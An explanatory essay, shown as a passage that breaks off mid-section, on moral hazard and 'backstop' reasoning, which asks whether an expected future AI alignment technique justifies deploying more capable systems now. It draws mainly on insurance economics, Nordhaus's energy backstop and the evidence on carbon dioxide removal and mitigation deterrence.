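# Moral hazard and future AI safety techniques: does an expected fix justify deploying more capable systems now?

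## What a backstop is and what moral hazard means

Moral hazard is the tendency of people to take more risk, or less care, when they expect someone or something else to absorb the consequences. The term comes from insurance, where holding a policy can make people less careful. A backstop is a technique that people expect to have later and that would limit the harm if present precautions are not enough. Both ideas matter in the dispute over whether a company may deploy a more capable AI system now by relying on safety methods that nobody has yet built or proved. Climate policy has had a similar argument. In 2018 a committee of the US National Academies warned against delaying emission cuts in the hope of removing the carbon dioxide later.

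Suppose a company has just trained a system stronger than anything it has released. Its researchers cannot yet show that the system will behave well when nobody checks its work, but they expect that in two years there will be a method that would make it safe. The company can deploy today and add the method when it arrives, or it can wait. Deploying today brings in revenue and useful work, but it also exposes the company and everyone else to whatever the system does in the meantime.

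Developers make AI systems more capable mainly by scaling, which means training them with more computing power. A more capable system does not automatically do what its developers want, so they also need alignment techniques, which are methods meant to make a system act as its developers and users intend, even when no one is checking. In one common technique, people compare pairs of answers and the developer trains the system towards the ones they prefer. Monitoring means that people or other AI systems inspect a system's actions, written reasoning or internal activity for signs of harmful behaviour, without changing the system itself. A company can therefore monitor a badly aligned system and catch some of what it does wrong.

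Deployment means putting a system to use, and it often begins before a public launch. In internal deployment, a company's own staff use the system, for instance to write code or run experiments. Public deployment makes it available to customers. A company that withholds a system from the public for two years may still take on part of the risk by using it internally.

### Moral hazard

Kenneth Arrow brought the term "moral hazard" into health economics in 1963, according to Grignon, Hurley and colleagues in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*. He borrowed it from the insurance industry, which had used it for lapses from correct behaviour. Arrow argued that markets do not offer complete cover against medical bills partly because cover changes what people do. Mark Pauly replied in 1968 that there was nothing immoral about this change. In a passage reprinted in Penn LDI's *The Economics of Moral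 Hazard*, he called the extra use of medical care "rational economic behavior", because its cost falls on everyone who bought the policy and so no single patient has a reason to hold back. Saying that a company faces moral hazard therefore does not accuse it of bad faith, since it may simply be responding to who bears the losses.

For example, a household might own a $200,000 house and have a 2 per cent chance each year of losing it to fire. An alarm system costing $1,500 a year would halve that chance.

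- With no insurance, the alarm saves the household $2,000 a year in expected losses, so it is worth buying.
- With full insurance, the $2,000 goes to the insurer. The household would be paying $1,500 for nothing, and it skips the alarm.
- If every household reasons this way, the insurer must charge each of them $4,000 to cover its claims. Had they all kept their alarms, each would have paid $2,000 in premium and $1,500 for the alarm, $500 less in total.

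Every household ends up worse off, yet none would gain by changing its behavior alone. Pauly described the same problem in medical care and compared it to a prisoners' dilemma, in a comment that Cambridge University Press reissued as *The economics of moral hazard* (2010). An insurer can respond by inspecting houses and charging less where it finds an alarm, or by leaving part of the loss with the owner. In this example, a household that cares only about expected cost would have to bear more than three quarters of the loss before the alarm paid for itself. A household that fears large losses would buy it even if it bore a smaller share.

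The amount of moral hazard varies between kinds of insurance, and the best evidence comes from health insurance. In 2008 Oregon had too few places in a public insurance programme and drew lots among about 75,000 applicants, which gave researchers a randomised experiment. Einav and Finkelstein (2017), in *Moral Hazard in Health Insurance*, report that insurance raised annual spending on health care by about 25 per cent and visits to emergency departments by 40 per cent.

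That result concerns what people spend once they need care, whereas the household with the alarm is careless before anything has gone wrong. The AI question is about this earlier carelessness, for which health insurance offers much weaker evidence. Einav and Finkelstein suggest this is because the medical bill is probably not the main harm of being ill, so a person with full cover still has strong reasons to stay well. In Oregon, cover increased preventive care, and the share of women getting a recommended mammogram rose by 19 percentage points. But a study of a Mexican insurance scheme found some evidence that flu shots and mammograms fell among people who gained cover.

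The evidence from other fields is just as mixed. Lean (2024), in *Navigating the ‘moral hazard’ argument in synthetic biology’s application*, cites an estimate that road deaths rise by 2 per cent for each percentage-point fall in the share of uninsured drivers, but notes that nobody has found a link between seat-belt laws and riskier driving. Lean also thinks the evidence on medical insurance is too thin to show a significant effect. The randomised experiments contradict this for spending, but Lean's doubt looks reasonable for carelessness about one's own health. Hudson, Botzen and colleagues (2017), in *Moral Hazard in Natural Disaster Insurance Markets*, looked for moral hazard in German and American survey data on disaster insurance and found none.

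Moral hazard can cost little because insurance contracts keep people careful, rather than because they would have been careful anyway. Jung and Jung (2025), in *Economics of Property Insurance*, used data on about 8.7 million American home insurance contracts to estimate that moral hazard costs about $7 a contract. They attribute the low figure to deductibles, the part of each loss that the owner pays before the insurer pays anything, and to limits on payouts. Together these leave households with about 29 per cent of expected losses, enough to keep them maintaining their roofs. Moral hazard also costs less in states that require inspections.

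A rescue that people merely expect comes without the terms of an insurance policy. Arnott and Stiglitz, in *Moral Hazard and Optimal Commodity Taxation*, define moral hazard to cover "implicit" as well as explicit insurance, and disaster aid is an example of the implicit kind. *Does Federal Disaster Assistance Reduce the Demand for Insurance Protection?* reports that when the average federal grant in a US postal district rises by $1,000, the average amount of insurance that residents want falls by up to $6,000. An alignment technique that may arrive in two years is more like the grant than an insurance policy, because nobody charges the company a premium for relying on it and no insurer inspects the company's safety measures. The insurance evidence doesn't show whether developers respond as those residents did.

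### Backstop

Merriam-Webster's *Backstop* dates the word to 1819, and The Spectator's *How many restaurants have actually gone bust?* (2018) traces that first use to cricket, where a backstop was the player now called the wicketkeeper. In baseball, the word later came to mean the fence behind the catcher.

Economists use the term more narrowly. Nordhaus (1973), in *The Allocation of Energy Resources*, defined a backstop technology as a set of processes that can meet energy demand from a practically unlimited resource. Such a technology may cost far more than the fuels in use today. His main candidate was the breeder reactor, a nuclear reactor that produces more fuel than it consumes. He estimated that the resources then worth extracting would power cars for perhaps 70 years, and that electricity from breeders would power them for about 100 million years.

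In his simplest case there are two ways to make electricity. Petroleum costs nothing to extract but runs out after T years; nuclear fuel never runs out but needs expensive plant. Once the oil is gone, electricity costs whatever the nuclear plant costs, p(T). Until then, oil left in the ground has to earn its owner as much as selling it and banking the money would. Its price therefore climbs at the interest rate r and reaches p(T) just as the last barrel goes. Working backwards gives the price today:

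p(0) = p(T) × e^(−rT)

Suppose nuclear electricity costs 10 cents a unit and the interest rate is 10 per cent. Electricity today then costs about 1 cent if there are 23 years of oil left, and about a tenth of a cent if there are 46. The backstop caps the cost of running out of oil, and the further off the switch to nuclear power is, the less reason anyone has to economise now.

Nordhaus concluded that it was best to use the cheap fuels and invest the savings in their replacements. The prospect of a later fix therefore reduces present restraint, and in his model this is efficient, provided the backstop works. Nordhaus acknowledged that he was relying on unproven technologies, but thought this tolerable because the economy could wait at least 100 years for the breeder or something like it, although synthetic liquid fuels were more urgent. If no backstop exists, his method cannot produce an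 answer, because energy prices become infinite and running out means extinction.

Nordhaus also checked how much his results depended on optimism about technology. When he made every process still in development or speculative a hundred times more expensive, the price of refined petroleum rose by less than 10 per cent. Robert Solow, commenting on the paper, suggested testing what happens if the new technologies arrive late instead of costing more. He noted that at Nordhaus's interest rate, a century's delay is equivalent to multiplying the cost by 10,000, which might well change the conclusions. Solow's check is the relevant one for the company with the two-year forecast, because the company is making a claim about a date.

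Another participant, Arnold Packer, pointed out that when a backstop is uncertain, the owner of the oil wants to sell now, before the backstop can make the oil worthless, while society wants to save it in case the backstop never arrives. A company that expects rivals to catch up during a two-year wait is in a position closer to the owner's.

Later writers used "backstop" more broadly. *Willingness to Pay for a Climate Backstop* (Nemet and Brandt, 2012) applied it to machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air. Air capture is a rescue because it works on carbon dioxide that people have already emitted, whereas a breeder reactor replaces oil before it runs out and has nothing to repair. The alignment technique in the two-year case is also a rescue, because it arrives when the system is already in use.

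The difference matters most when the backstop fails. If a substitute is late, fuel becomes scarce and buyers can cut back as its price rises, whereas a late rescue may come after the harm it was meant to limit. Nordhaus found a similar problem with nuclear waste, which he called a "Faustian bargain" with future generations. It leaves them a small risk of disaster, and nobody can judge how small until long after the bargain is made.

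### Three complaints about relying on a backstop

Critics of backstops often make three complaints without distinguishing them. The first is that supporters overestimate how much the backstop will do or how soon it will arrive. The second is that people make less effort now because they expect the backstop. The third is that the losses fall on people other than those who take the risk.

Each can be true without the others. Suppose the company's two-year estimate is wrong, but it still keeps the system locked away and spends as much on safeguards as before. It has overrated the technique, but nothing else has changed. In Nordhaus's model, people burn oil faster because they correctly foresee the breeder reactor. If the same people pay the higher price afterwards, their behaviour has changed, but they haven't made a mistake or harmed anyone else.

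A government guarantee can shift costs onto others without changing anyone's behaviour. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the US government should "backstop" the company's spending on chips and data centres. The company's executives hurriedly took back the remark, Clare Duffy reported for CNN. Such a guarantee would pay out reliably, and OpenAI might have built the same data centres without it. Taxpayers would still bear the loss if the investment failed, which was the objection in a letter that the Senate Banking Committee published.

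Strictly speaking, moral hazard is the complaint about behaviour, usually behaviour that arises because someone else will bear the losses. Some writers use the term more broadly. Lean, who cites a count of sixteen different "moral hazard" objections to geoengineering alone, also includes cases where people simply overestimate a technology. This broad use is a problem because the remedies differ. Better measurement corrects an overestimate, but it does nothing about a company that has judged the odds correctly and leaves the losses to others.

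Reduced effort also doesn't prove that a backstop does harm on balance. Lean argues that an environmental technology can improve the outcome even though people take more risk, if it is effective enough. Similarly, if an alignment technique halves the harm from each use of a system and developers respond by allowing 50% more use, total harm falls by a quarter. If they more than double the use, total harm rises, even though the technique works as they expected.

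## What the National Academies said about carbon removal

The warning against waiting for carbon removal comes from the National Academies' *Negative Emissions Technologies and Reliable Sequestration* (2019), which an expert committee first released in 2018. Carbon removal means taking carbon dioxide out of the air and storing it, for instance in trees or deep underground. The committee called the methods for doing this negative emissions technologies, and it had to work out how much each could remove, at what cost, and what research would improve it.

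In its summary, the National Academies committee wrote that any argument for delaying emission cuts because removal methods can serve as a backstop later "drastically misrepresents their current capacities and the likely pace of research progress". The committee was claiming both that removal cannot yet do what the argument requires and that research probably won't close the gap quickly. Either claim could be wrong while the other held, because a method's current capacity doesn't determine how fast it will improve.

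Neither claim is about how people behave. The committee raises moral hazard elsewhere in the summary, under its first conclusion, and only as a "possibility" that large-scale removal in the future could weaken people's will to cut emissions now. It did not estimate how likely this was, and the evidence on whether removal delays cuts comes mostly from other researchers. In the backstop sentence, the committee is therefore objecting that people overrate the fix.

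### What removal could do in 2018

The committee counted only removal that was safe and cost no more than $100 a tonne with the technology of the time. It called a method safe if it was highly confident that the method would not do large harm to society, the economy or the environment. A charge of $100 a tonne would add roughly a dollar to the price of a gallon of petrol. The committee gave its estimates in gigatonnes (billions of tonnes) of carbon dioxide a year, at a time when the world was emitting greenhouse gases equivalent to more than 50 gigatonnes a year.

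| Method | Cost per tonne | Safe rate worldwide (gigatonnes a year) | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restoring coastal wetlands | up to $20 | 0.13 | Poor knowledge of future uptake |
| Planting and regrowing forests | up to $20 | 1 | Competition for land |
| Changing how people manage forests | up to $20 | 1.5 | Low uptake by landowners |
| Storing more carbon in farm soils | up to $100 | 3 | Little carbon stored per hectare |
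| Bioenergy with carbon capture | $20 to $100 | 3.5 to 5.2 | Supply of plant material |
| Direct air capture | over $100 | 0 | Cost |
| Carbon mineralisation | over $20 | unknown | Basic science |
| **Total** | | **9.13 to 10.83** | |

The figure for planting forests is low because the committee wanted to spare farmland and wildlife. More aggressive planting and forest management could together remove as much as 9 gigatonnes a year, but would take up 350 to 500 million hectares and seriously damage food supplies and biodiversity.

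Farm soils and managed forests can hold only so much carbon. The committee assumed that both would go on gaining it for about 30 years and then level off. Together they supply 4.5 gigatonnes of removal a year, so nearly half of the annual total would end three decades after the work began. A later owner can also plough the soil or fell the trees and put the carbon back in the air.

Bioenergy with carbon capture means making energy from plant material, then capturing and burying the carbon dioxide this gives off. It has the largest estimate in the table, which assumes that all the plant material is waste. Removing more than that would require growing crops for the purpose, and each additional gigatonne a year would need 30 to 43 million hectares. Ten gigatonnes would need 300 to 430 million hectares, roughly between the areas of India and the European Union. Some studies put this at almost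 40 per cent of the world's cropland, and the committee expected demand for food to double by midcentury.

Direct air capture got a zero because nobody could do it at an acceptable price, although the machines already worked. The Swiss company Climeworks was running the only commercial one and reported a cost of $600 a tonne, six times the committee's limit. The committee thought demand could reach tens of gigatonnes a year if the price fell to $100. Energy use was also a problem. Capturing a tonne of carbon dioxide takes 5 to 10 gigajoules, while burning enough petrol to emit a tonne releases about 13. Capturing the emissions from petrol would therefore use between two fifths and three quarters of the energy it supplied.

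Carbon mineralisation makes carbon dioxide react with certain rocks to form a solid. Suitable rock is practically unlimited, but the committee could not estimate how much carbon dioxide the method could remove, because researchers knew too little about how fast the reactions would go or how the mining and crushing would affect soil and water.

The rows add up to about 10 gigatonnes a year, yet the National Academies committee concluded that safe and affordable removal came to "significantly less" than that. Reaching the total would require every farmer and forest owner to adopt the recommended practices, although many have ignored practices that would save them money. It would also require someone to collect all the farm, forest and town waste worth collecting and take it to a plant that can use it. The committee therefore warned that the achievable amount might be smaller "by a factor of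 two or more", or about 5 gigatonnes a year or less.

### How much the world needs, and how soon

The committee estimated that the world would need to remove about 10 gigatonnes of carbon dioxide a year by midcentury and 20 by 2100. It took these figures from scenarios that keep warming below 2°C, in which net emissions fall from more than 50 gigatonnes a year to under 20 by midcentury and to about zero by the end of the century. Removal has to offset the roughly 10 to 20 gigatonnes of emissions that are very hard to eliminate, such as methane and nitrous oxide from farming. If removal can reach 5 gigatonnes a year, it would meet half of the need in 2050 and a quarter in 2100.

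These scenarios already assume that the world makes deep cuts in emissions. Removal is needed for the emissions that remain, so none is left to offset the extra emissions that a delay would cause. Anyone who argues for delay because removal will come later is in effect counting the same tonnes of removal twice. Edwards, Geden and colleagues (2026) found in *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal*, the latest edition of a regular assessment of the field, that delaying emission cuts by ten years would raise the peak temperature and significantly increase the total removal needed.

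The committee illustrated the problem of pace with underground injection. The United States was injecting 65 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, either to force more oil out of the ground or to store the gas in deep saline rock. Suppose this grows by 10 per cent a year. The number of years it takes to reach 1 gigatonne is

n = ln(1000 / 65) / ln(1.10) ≈ 28.7

Growth at that rate from 2018 would reach 1 gigatonne in about 2047 and 10 gigatonnes 24 years later. The first gigatonne would take 15 years at 20 per cent annual growth and 56 years at 5 per cent. The committee expected that every removal method would have to grow by at least 10 per cent a year, and that shortages of materials, pipelines, permits and trained workers could slow them all.

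This example is about construction, but the committee's warning was about research, for which it had less evidence. It wrote that removal would need "uncertain research breakthroughs", but gave no date by which air capture might cost $100 a tonne, and it allowed that the cost might fall quickly. The research plan did set aside ten years for work on air capture, including a demonstration plant that would remove more than 10,000 tonnes a year. Removing a gigatonne a year would take 100,000 plants of that size. The committee's claim about pace was therefore mostly expert judgement, without the method-by-method estimates that supported its claim about capacity.

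### Why the committee still wanted more research

The same committee recommended that the United States start a large research programme on removal as soon as practicable. The projects it listed for direct air capture alone would cost $181 million to $240 million a year for ten years. It pointed out that the federal government had spent more than $22 billion on renewable energy research between 1978 and 2013 and nothing comparable on removal, even though removal might have to supply about 30 per cent of the net reduction in emissions this century.

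The recommendation is consistent with the warning. Removing a tonne of carbon dioxide from the air has the same effect on the climate as not emitting it, so the National Academies committee wanted governments to choose whichever was cheaper and less disruptive. Removal suits aviation because aircraft have few alternatives to liquid fuel. Burning a litre emits about 2.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide, and removing that at $100 a tonne would add 25 cents to the price. Some forest projects cost less than $20 a tonne, which is cheaper than most ways of cutting emissions.

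For these reasons the committee called removal part of the "mitigation portfolio", to use alongside emission cuts. It disagreed with the view, which it had met repeatedly, that removal would come later, once emissions were close to zero. It also objected to postponing cuts in the expectation of removal that did not yet exist. Paying for research makes a backstop more likely, but it doesn't make it safe to act as if the research had already succeeded.

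Some economists see more room for delay. In *The Economics of Carbon Dioxide Removal* (2025), Edenhofer, Franks and colleagues present a model in which the best policy can let temperatures rise above the long-term target for a time and bring them down later, when progress has made removal cheaper. This flexibility lowers the total cost of dealing with climate change. Like Nordhaus's case for burning cheap fuel now, their argument depends on the technology becoming available. But Nordhaus thought the economy could wait a century, whereas the committee's scenarios needed 10 gigatonnes of removal a year in about three decades. Edenhofer and colleagues also warn that costs are so uncertain that later removal may never make up for cuts that governments put off today.

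### What has happened since

Trees still do nearly all of today's carbon removal. Smith, Grassi and colleagues (2026), in *Current levels of CDR*, estimate that new and regrown forests removed an average of about 2,200 million tonnes a year between 2014 and 2023, with little change since the mid-2010s. All the newer methods together removed 2.04 million tonnes in 2025, about a thousandth as much. Most of that came from biochar, a charcoal made from plant material and usually dug into soil. Direct air capture removed 1,500 tonnes, which the world emits in just over a second.

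An earlier edition of the same assessment credited air capture with removing 4,000 tonnes in 2023, because it assumed that Orca, Climeworks' first plant in Iceland, was running at full capacity. Smith and colleagues then checked the registries that certify removal and found that Orca had captured far less. They now calculate that air capture grew 18-fold between 2023 and 2025, which implies that it removed only about 80 tonnes in 2023.

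The newer methods grew by an average of 36 per cent a year from 2020 to 2025. At that rate they would pass 1 gigatonne a year in about 2045, a much faster rise than in the committee's example of underground injection. But they are starting from so little that the outlook for the next decade is poor. The most ambitious scenarios that Edwards and colleagues examined require 70 million tonnes a year from these methods by 2030. Growth of 36 per cent a year would bring them to about 9 million, and the projects now running or under construction add up to 8.4 million.

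Forecasts based on companies' plans have been much too high. The first edition of the assessment projected that the newer methods would remove more than 11 million tonnes in 2025, over five times what they achieved. Smith and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to one American project to collect carbon dioxide from 30 ethanol plants and pipe it to North Dakota. Local people opposed the pipeline, a problem no laboratory breakthrough would have prevented, and the developer has suspended construction until 2028.

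Air capture also remains expensive. Fuss, Lunstrum and colleagues (2026), in *Costs and Potentials*, put the present cost at $400 to $2,500 a tonne, drawing on a review by van der Spek, Bardow and colleagues (2025), in *An ecosystem of carbon dioxide removal reviews*. Fuss and colleagues think it could fall to between $100 and $600 once the world is capturing gigatonnes. Even the lowest figure only just meets the committee's limit, and reaching it would first require paying for an enormous number of expensive plants. Van der Spek and colleagues conclude that the technology can grow only with long-term government support, like the support renewable energy received.

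Buyers paid an average of $593 a tonne for air capture in 2025, up from $315 in 2024, according to *Voluntary demand for Carbon Dioxide Removal* (Johnstone, Probst and colleagues, 2026). Few deals have public prices, and a company may sell above or below its costs, so this is weak evidence that costs are rising, though better evidence that they have not collapsed.

Most of the air capture that customers have bought has not happened yet. In 2024 and 2025 they signed contracts for about 1.08 million tonnes, while registries issued credits for 1,801 tonnes of completed removal, or about one tonne for every 600 sold. Many of the contracts are for delivery years from now, so the gap doesn't show that sellers have defaulted. Johnstone and colleagues also found that Microsoft contracted for 82 per cent of all the newer kinds of removal sold in those two years. S&P Global puts Microsoft's total at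 more than 36.4 million tonnes, against about 1.8 million for the next largest buyer. Reports in April 2026 suggested that Microsoft was pausing its purchases.

The largest plants have run late or below capacity. Climeworks opened Mammoth, its second plant in Iceland, in May 2024 with 12 of a planned 72 collectors, and stopped building when the weather kept them below their expected output. Jendrischik (2026), in *Climeworks Mammoth*, reports that the company has since rebuilt two of the collectors, which now perform as designed, and that it says it has more than halved operating costs per tonne. Mammoth removed 675 tonnes in the first half of 2026, up from 119 in the same months of 2025, but it is still running at about 6 per cent of the output Climeworks gives for the finished plant. The company has set no date for the other 60 collectors. In Texas, the oil company Occidental is building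 a plant called Stratos to capture up to 500,000 tonnes a year. It was due to start at the end of 2024, but Hiar (2026), in *World's largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026*, reports that Occidental now expects a two-year delay.

The committee could give no rate for mineralisation, but the method now has a customer. Gulam (2026), in *Oman’s 44.01 secures $11.7mn carbon-removal offtake deals*, reports that the company 44.01 will turn 20,932 tonnes of carbon dioxide into rock underground between 2028 and 2031. The price works out at about $560 a tonne.

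The committee's claim about capacity has held up well. Eight years later, it would still have to list the capacity of air capture at $100 a tonne as zero. The claim about pace is harder to judge. Progress has been slow, but this is partly due to local opposition, a shortage of customers and what Edwards and colleagues call the dismantling of climate policy in the United States, none of which is a failure of research. How fast a technology improves also depends on how much people spend on it, so a forecast of slow progress can partly cause slow progress by discouraging spending. Most of the time between the committee's report and midcentury also still remains.

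### The capacity test

The committee's warning applies to more than carbon. Whenever somebody offers a future fix as a reason to take fewer precautions today, two questions test the argument:

1. What can the backstop do now?
2. How fast is research likely to improve it?

The answer to the first should be a measured result, at a cost and with side effects that people would accept. Orca's rated capacity was about 50 times what the plant seems to have captured in 2023, so a designer's figure is a poor substitute. The answer to the second only means something next to a date. If the backstop can now do an amount C, and people will need an amount N in T years, then it has to improve each year by

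g = (N / C)^(1/T) − 1

The newer removal methods together would have to grow by 28 per cent a year to get from 2.04 million tonnes in 2025 to 1 gigatonne a year by 2050. They have grown faster than that recently, so the target is conceivable, though few industries keep up such a rate for 25 years. Air capture alone, starting from 1,500 tonnes, would have to grow by 71 per cent a year to reach the same target.

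The formula fails when C is zero, as it was for air capture under the committee's price limit, because no growth rate can raise zero to a gigatonne. The argument for delay then depends entirely on a breakthrough, and nobody can predict from a trend when a breakthrough will come.

N can also change. Delaying emissions cuts leaves more carbon dioxide to remove, so anyone who proposes a delay has to calculate N with the delay included. A backstop that would have been big enough without the delay may then be too small.

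## How expected carbon removal can weaken present emission cuts

A government that expects to remove carbon dioxide in 2070 may emit more of it today. Climate researchers use the term mitigation deterrence for cases where the prospect or pursuit of carbon removal reduces or delays emission cuts. The National Academies committee raised it only as a possibility. Other researchers have since looked for it in computer models, national climate plans and experiments on members of the public, and their results vary greatly with the type of evidence they used.

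### How a promise of removal enters a plan

Much climate planning starts from integrated assessment models, which combine the economy, the energy system and the climate in one computer model. A modeller sets a limit on warming in 2100 and supplies a list of technologies with their costs. The model calculates the cheapest way to meet the limit over the whole century. If the list includes carbon removal, the resulting pathway can exceed the emissions budget for some decades and remove the excess from the air later.

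Whether it does so depends largely on the discount rate, which is the yearly rate at which the model marks down future costs. At a discount rate r, a cost C that falls due in t years counts today as

C / (1 + r)^t

Suppose removing a tonne of carbon dioxide will cost $300 in 50 years' time. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, that is equivalent to about $26 today. Avoiding the tonne now for $100 is almost four times as expensive, so a model that minimises discounted cost postpones the cut. At 3 per cent, removal is equivalent to $68 today, and the model still postpones the cut. At 1 per cent, it is equivalent to $182, and the model makes the cut now. The two options cost the same at a rate of about 2.2 per cent, so the choice can depend on the discount rate, which has nothing to do with how well removal works.

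Discounting has a sound basis, because $26 invested at 5 per cent grows to about $300 in 50 years. But the plan doesn't require anyone to invest the $26, so people in the 2070s may have to pay the $300 themselves. The calculation also assumes that removal will be available.

Allowing for failure changes the answer less than one might expect, because discounting also shrinks the loss from failure. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the removal never happens and the tonne stays in the air, postponing the cut is still cheaper on average unless that tonne does more than about $4,500 of harm, valued as of 50 years from now.

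Finally, governments adopt the path. The UN's climate science panel, the IPCC, collects these scenarios. In those that limit warming to 1.5°C in 2100 with little or no overshoot, greenhouse gas emissions fall by 34 to 60 per cent between 2019 and 2030. Stuart-Smith, White and colleagues (2025), in *Implications of states’ dependence on carbon dioxide removal*, attribute this wide range mainly to the possible availability of removal. A government that chooses the slowest cuts in this range can say it is following a recognised path to 1.5°C, although the path depends on removal that nobody has yet built.

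### What models do when removal is assumed and then fails

In *Confronting mitigation deterrence in low-carbon scenarios*, Grant, Hawkes and colleagues (2021) ran one of these models with and without carbon removal. Its scenarios had to have a 66 per cent chance of keeping warming to about 1.75°C. Those with removal could include planting forests, using bioenergy with carbon capture, and capturing carbon dioxide directly from the air.

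| Discount rate | 2030 emissions with removal (gigatonnes of CO2) | 2030 emissions without removal (gigatonnes of CO2) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20.1 | 10.7 |
| 3% | 24.2 | 11.4 |
| 5% | 28.6 | 12.1 |

In the model, raising the discount rate from 1 to 5 per cent adds 8.5 gigatonnes to emissions in 2030 if carbon removal is available. Without removal, the same change adds only 1.4 gigatonnes, because the reductions can't be put off to later decades.

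Cutting emissions more slowly has advantages. In the model, emission cuts cost about 3 per cent of the world's income over the century without removal, compared with about 1 per cent with it. The cost without removal peaks at 5 to 6 per cent in the mid-2030s, and much of the early reduction comes from people using less energy. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that such a fast change could hurt poorer households most. Anyone certain that removal would arrive would have good reasons to wait for it.

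They then made removal uncertain, so that it would either become available after 2030 or never arrive, and had the model set cuts for the 2020s before the outcome was known. With a 20 per cent chance of failure, the best level of emissions in 2030 dropped from 28.6 gigatonnes to about 12, almost as low as if removal were impossible. Even a 10 per cent chance of failure raised the model's emission cut over the decade from 30 per cent to 70 per cent, the team wrote in Carbon Brief's *Emissions should fall ‘twice as fast’ in case negative emissions fail* (2021).

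This reaction is much stronger than in the $4,500 example because the model treats the temperature limit as unbreakable. If emissions fall slowly in the 2020s and removal then fails, no path in the model stays within 1.75°C and still meets the world's demand for energy. The model's solution therefore avoids that position at almost any cost. With a 2°C limit, recovery from a failure is still possible, though very expensive, so the solution hedges less. A planner willing to accept a little more warming to save money would presumably hedge even less.

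Grant and colleagues also modelled a scenario in which the world cut emissions each decade on the assumption that large-scale removal would arrive in the next, but it never did. By 2100 the world had emitted over 400 gigatonnes more than its budget, and warming had passed the limit by about 0.3°C. In the opposite scenario, the world cut emissions as if removal would never arrive, then used it as an extra when it did. Warming ended the century at about 1.2°C, and the cost was 20 per cent higher than on the path without removal.

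These results depend on a highly simplified model in which a single planner minimises costs for the whole world, removal either works or doesn't, and the planner learns which soon after 2030. In practice, removal is more likely to arrive late and only in part, as air capture has so far. The model can show how much damage governments would do if they planned this way, but not whether they do.

### How deterrence could add 1.4°C

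Markusson and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond ‘doing both’*, warn that deterrence could push warming 0.3 to 1.5°C past the 1.5°C limit. The low figure matches the scenario in which the world never learns. The high figure draws on a worst-case estimate from 2020, although that estimate is only 1.4°C. The 2020 estimate adds up three ways in which expecting removal could leave more carbon in the air. It is measured in tonnes of carbon, each equivalent to about 3.7 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

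One way this can happen is that a plan replaces some emission cuts with carbon removal, and the removal then fails. Scenarios for 1.5°C contained 71 to 281 gigatonnes of carbon removal by 2100, or up to 327 in models that included air capture. Comparisons between scenarios suggest that about 70 per cent of this removal replaces emission cuts. If all of that 70 per cent failed, an extra 50 to 229 gigatonnes of carbon would stay in the air.

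Removal can also cause emissions, known as rebounds. When oil companies use captured carbon dioxide to force out more oil, they store about 82 kilograms of carbon underground for each extra barrel, but the barrel releases 117 to 155 kilograms. Growing plants for bioenergy can add more emissions if farmers clear land for them. Together these effects total 25 to 134 gigatonnes.

The remaining way, labelled "imagined offsets" in the estimate, is the closest to moral hazard. Suppose volunteers plant trees that will absorb 100 tonnes of carbon. The volunteers, the organisers, the landowner and a company that buys the carbon credits may each feel free to emit 100 tonnes, so 100 tonnes of removal could excuse 400 tonnes of emissions. The estimate for this effect starts with all the emission cuts that would cost more than $100 a tonne of carbon dioxide, because supporters often promise removal at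 around that price. Subtracting the emissions that the 1.5°C target still allows and the removal already counted leaves 182 to 297 gigatonnes of cuts that people might abandon.

The three largest figures cannot occur together. The more removal a plan contains, the fewer cuts are left to abandon, so the highest figure for substitution goes with the lowest for imagined offsets:

229 + 134 + 182 = 545 gigatonnes of carbon

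That equals about 50 years of carbon dioxide emissions at the present rate. Warming rises roughly in proportion to total carbon emitted. At a middling estimate of 1.65°C per 1,000 gigatonnes, the extra warming is 0.9°C. At the top of the IPCC's range, 2.57°C, it is 1.4°C.

Reaching 1.4°C therefore requires all the removal to fail, everyone to abandon every expensive cut, and the climate to be unusually sensitive to carbon. Some of these assumptions are also hard to combine. Removal plants can supply gas to oil fields only if they are built, so companies would have to build them first and see them fail later. The estimate also omits side benefits, such as air capture research that makes it cheaper to capture carbon dioxide at factories. It has no stated probability and is best read as an upper limit on the damage under its own assumptions about future emissions.

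### What national plans rely on

Stuart-Smith and colleagues searched the climate strategies of 71 states, as of May 2024, for the amount of carbon removal each expected. Sixteen states planned to use bioenergy with carbon capture, but only nine said how much they expected it to remove. Twelve planned to use direct air capture, and five gave an amount. Switzerland, one of the five, plans to capture 4.9 million tonnes a year from the air in 2050, over 3,000 times the amount captured worldwide in 2025. In one Canadian scenario, air capture in 2050 ranges from zero to 133 million tonnes.

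Twenty-one of the states with a net-zero target, including China, India and Japan, did not estimate how much they would still be emitting when they reached it, so nobody can work out how much carbon removal they need.

Finland is the clearest example of expected removal substituting for emission cuts. Its government described one route to its target that used large amounts of removal from bioenergy, and another that used none and therefore needed "extremely stringent" emission cuts in every sector. Finland had also expected its forests and other land to absorb a net 22.7 million tonnes in 2035. It has since lowered that forecast to 2.8 million, partly because it adopted new methods for measuring emissions from drained peatland.

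To estimate the global effect of such shortfalls, Stuart-Smith and colleagues reduced the amount of carbon removal in 97 of the IPCC's 1.5°C scenarios. With any reduction they tested, some scenarios no longer returned below 1.5°C this century. They regard even a 75 per cent shortfall as plausible, because about half of the scenarios need removal to grow at least fourfold by 2060, and it may not grow at all.

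A government's plan to rely on carbon removal doesn't prove that it would have cut emissions more without removal. Some of the planned removal is meant to offset emissions from farming and steelmaking, where there may be few cuts to deter. Governments also tend to miss their existing targets, which suggests that many other obstacles limit their cuts. The Finnish case comes closest to a comparison because the same government described its plans with and without the technology. Those plans show what Finland would have needed to do without the technology, but not whether Finland would have done it.

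### Experiments on individuals

If the prospect of a technical fix makes ordinary people care less about emissions, an experiment should be able to detect it. Most researchers have tested how people respond to the idea of solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight into space, for instance with particles in the upper atmosphere. This is an imperfect stand-in for carbon removal because it leaves the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and many people find the idea alarming.

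The largest study, Merk and Wagner's *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, covers both carbon removal and solar geoengineering. Merk and Wagner showed about 340,000 Facebook users advertisements for a large American environmental group and counted how many liked the group's page or signed up for its newsletter. In their first experiment, with about 171,600 users in 2018, the advertisements mentioned solar geoengineering but not carbon removal. Those that presented solar geoengineering as part of a sensible climate policy drew about as many likes as those that presented clean technology the same way.

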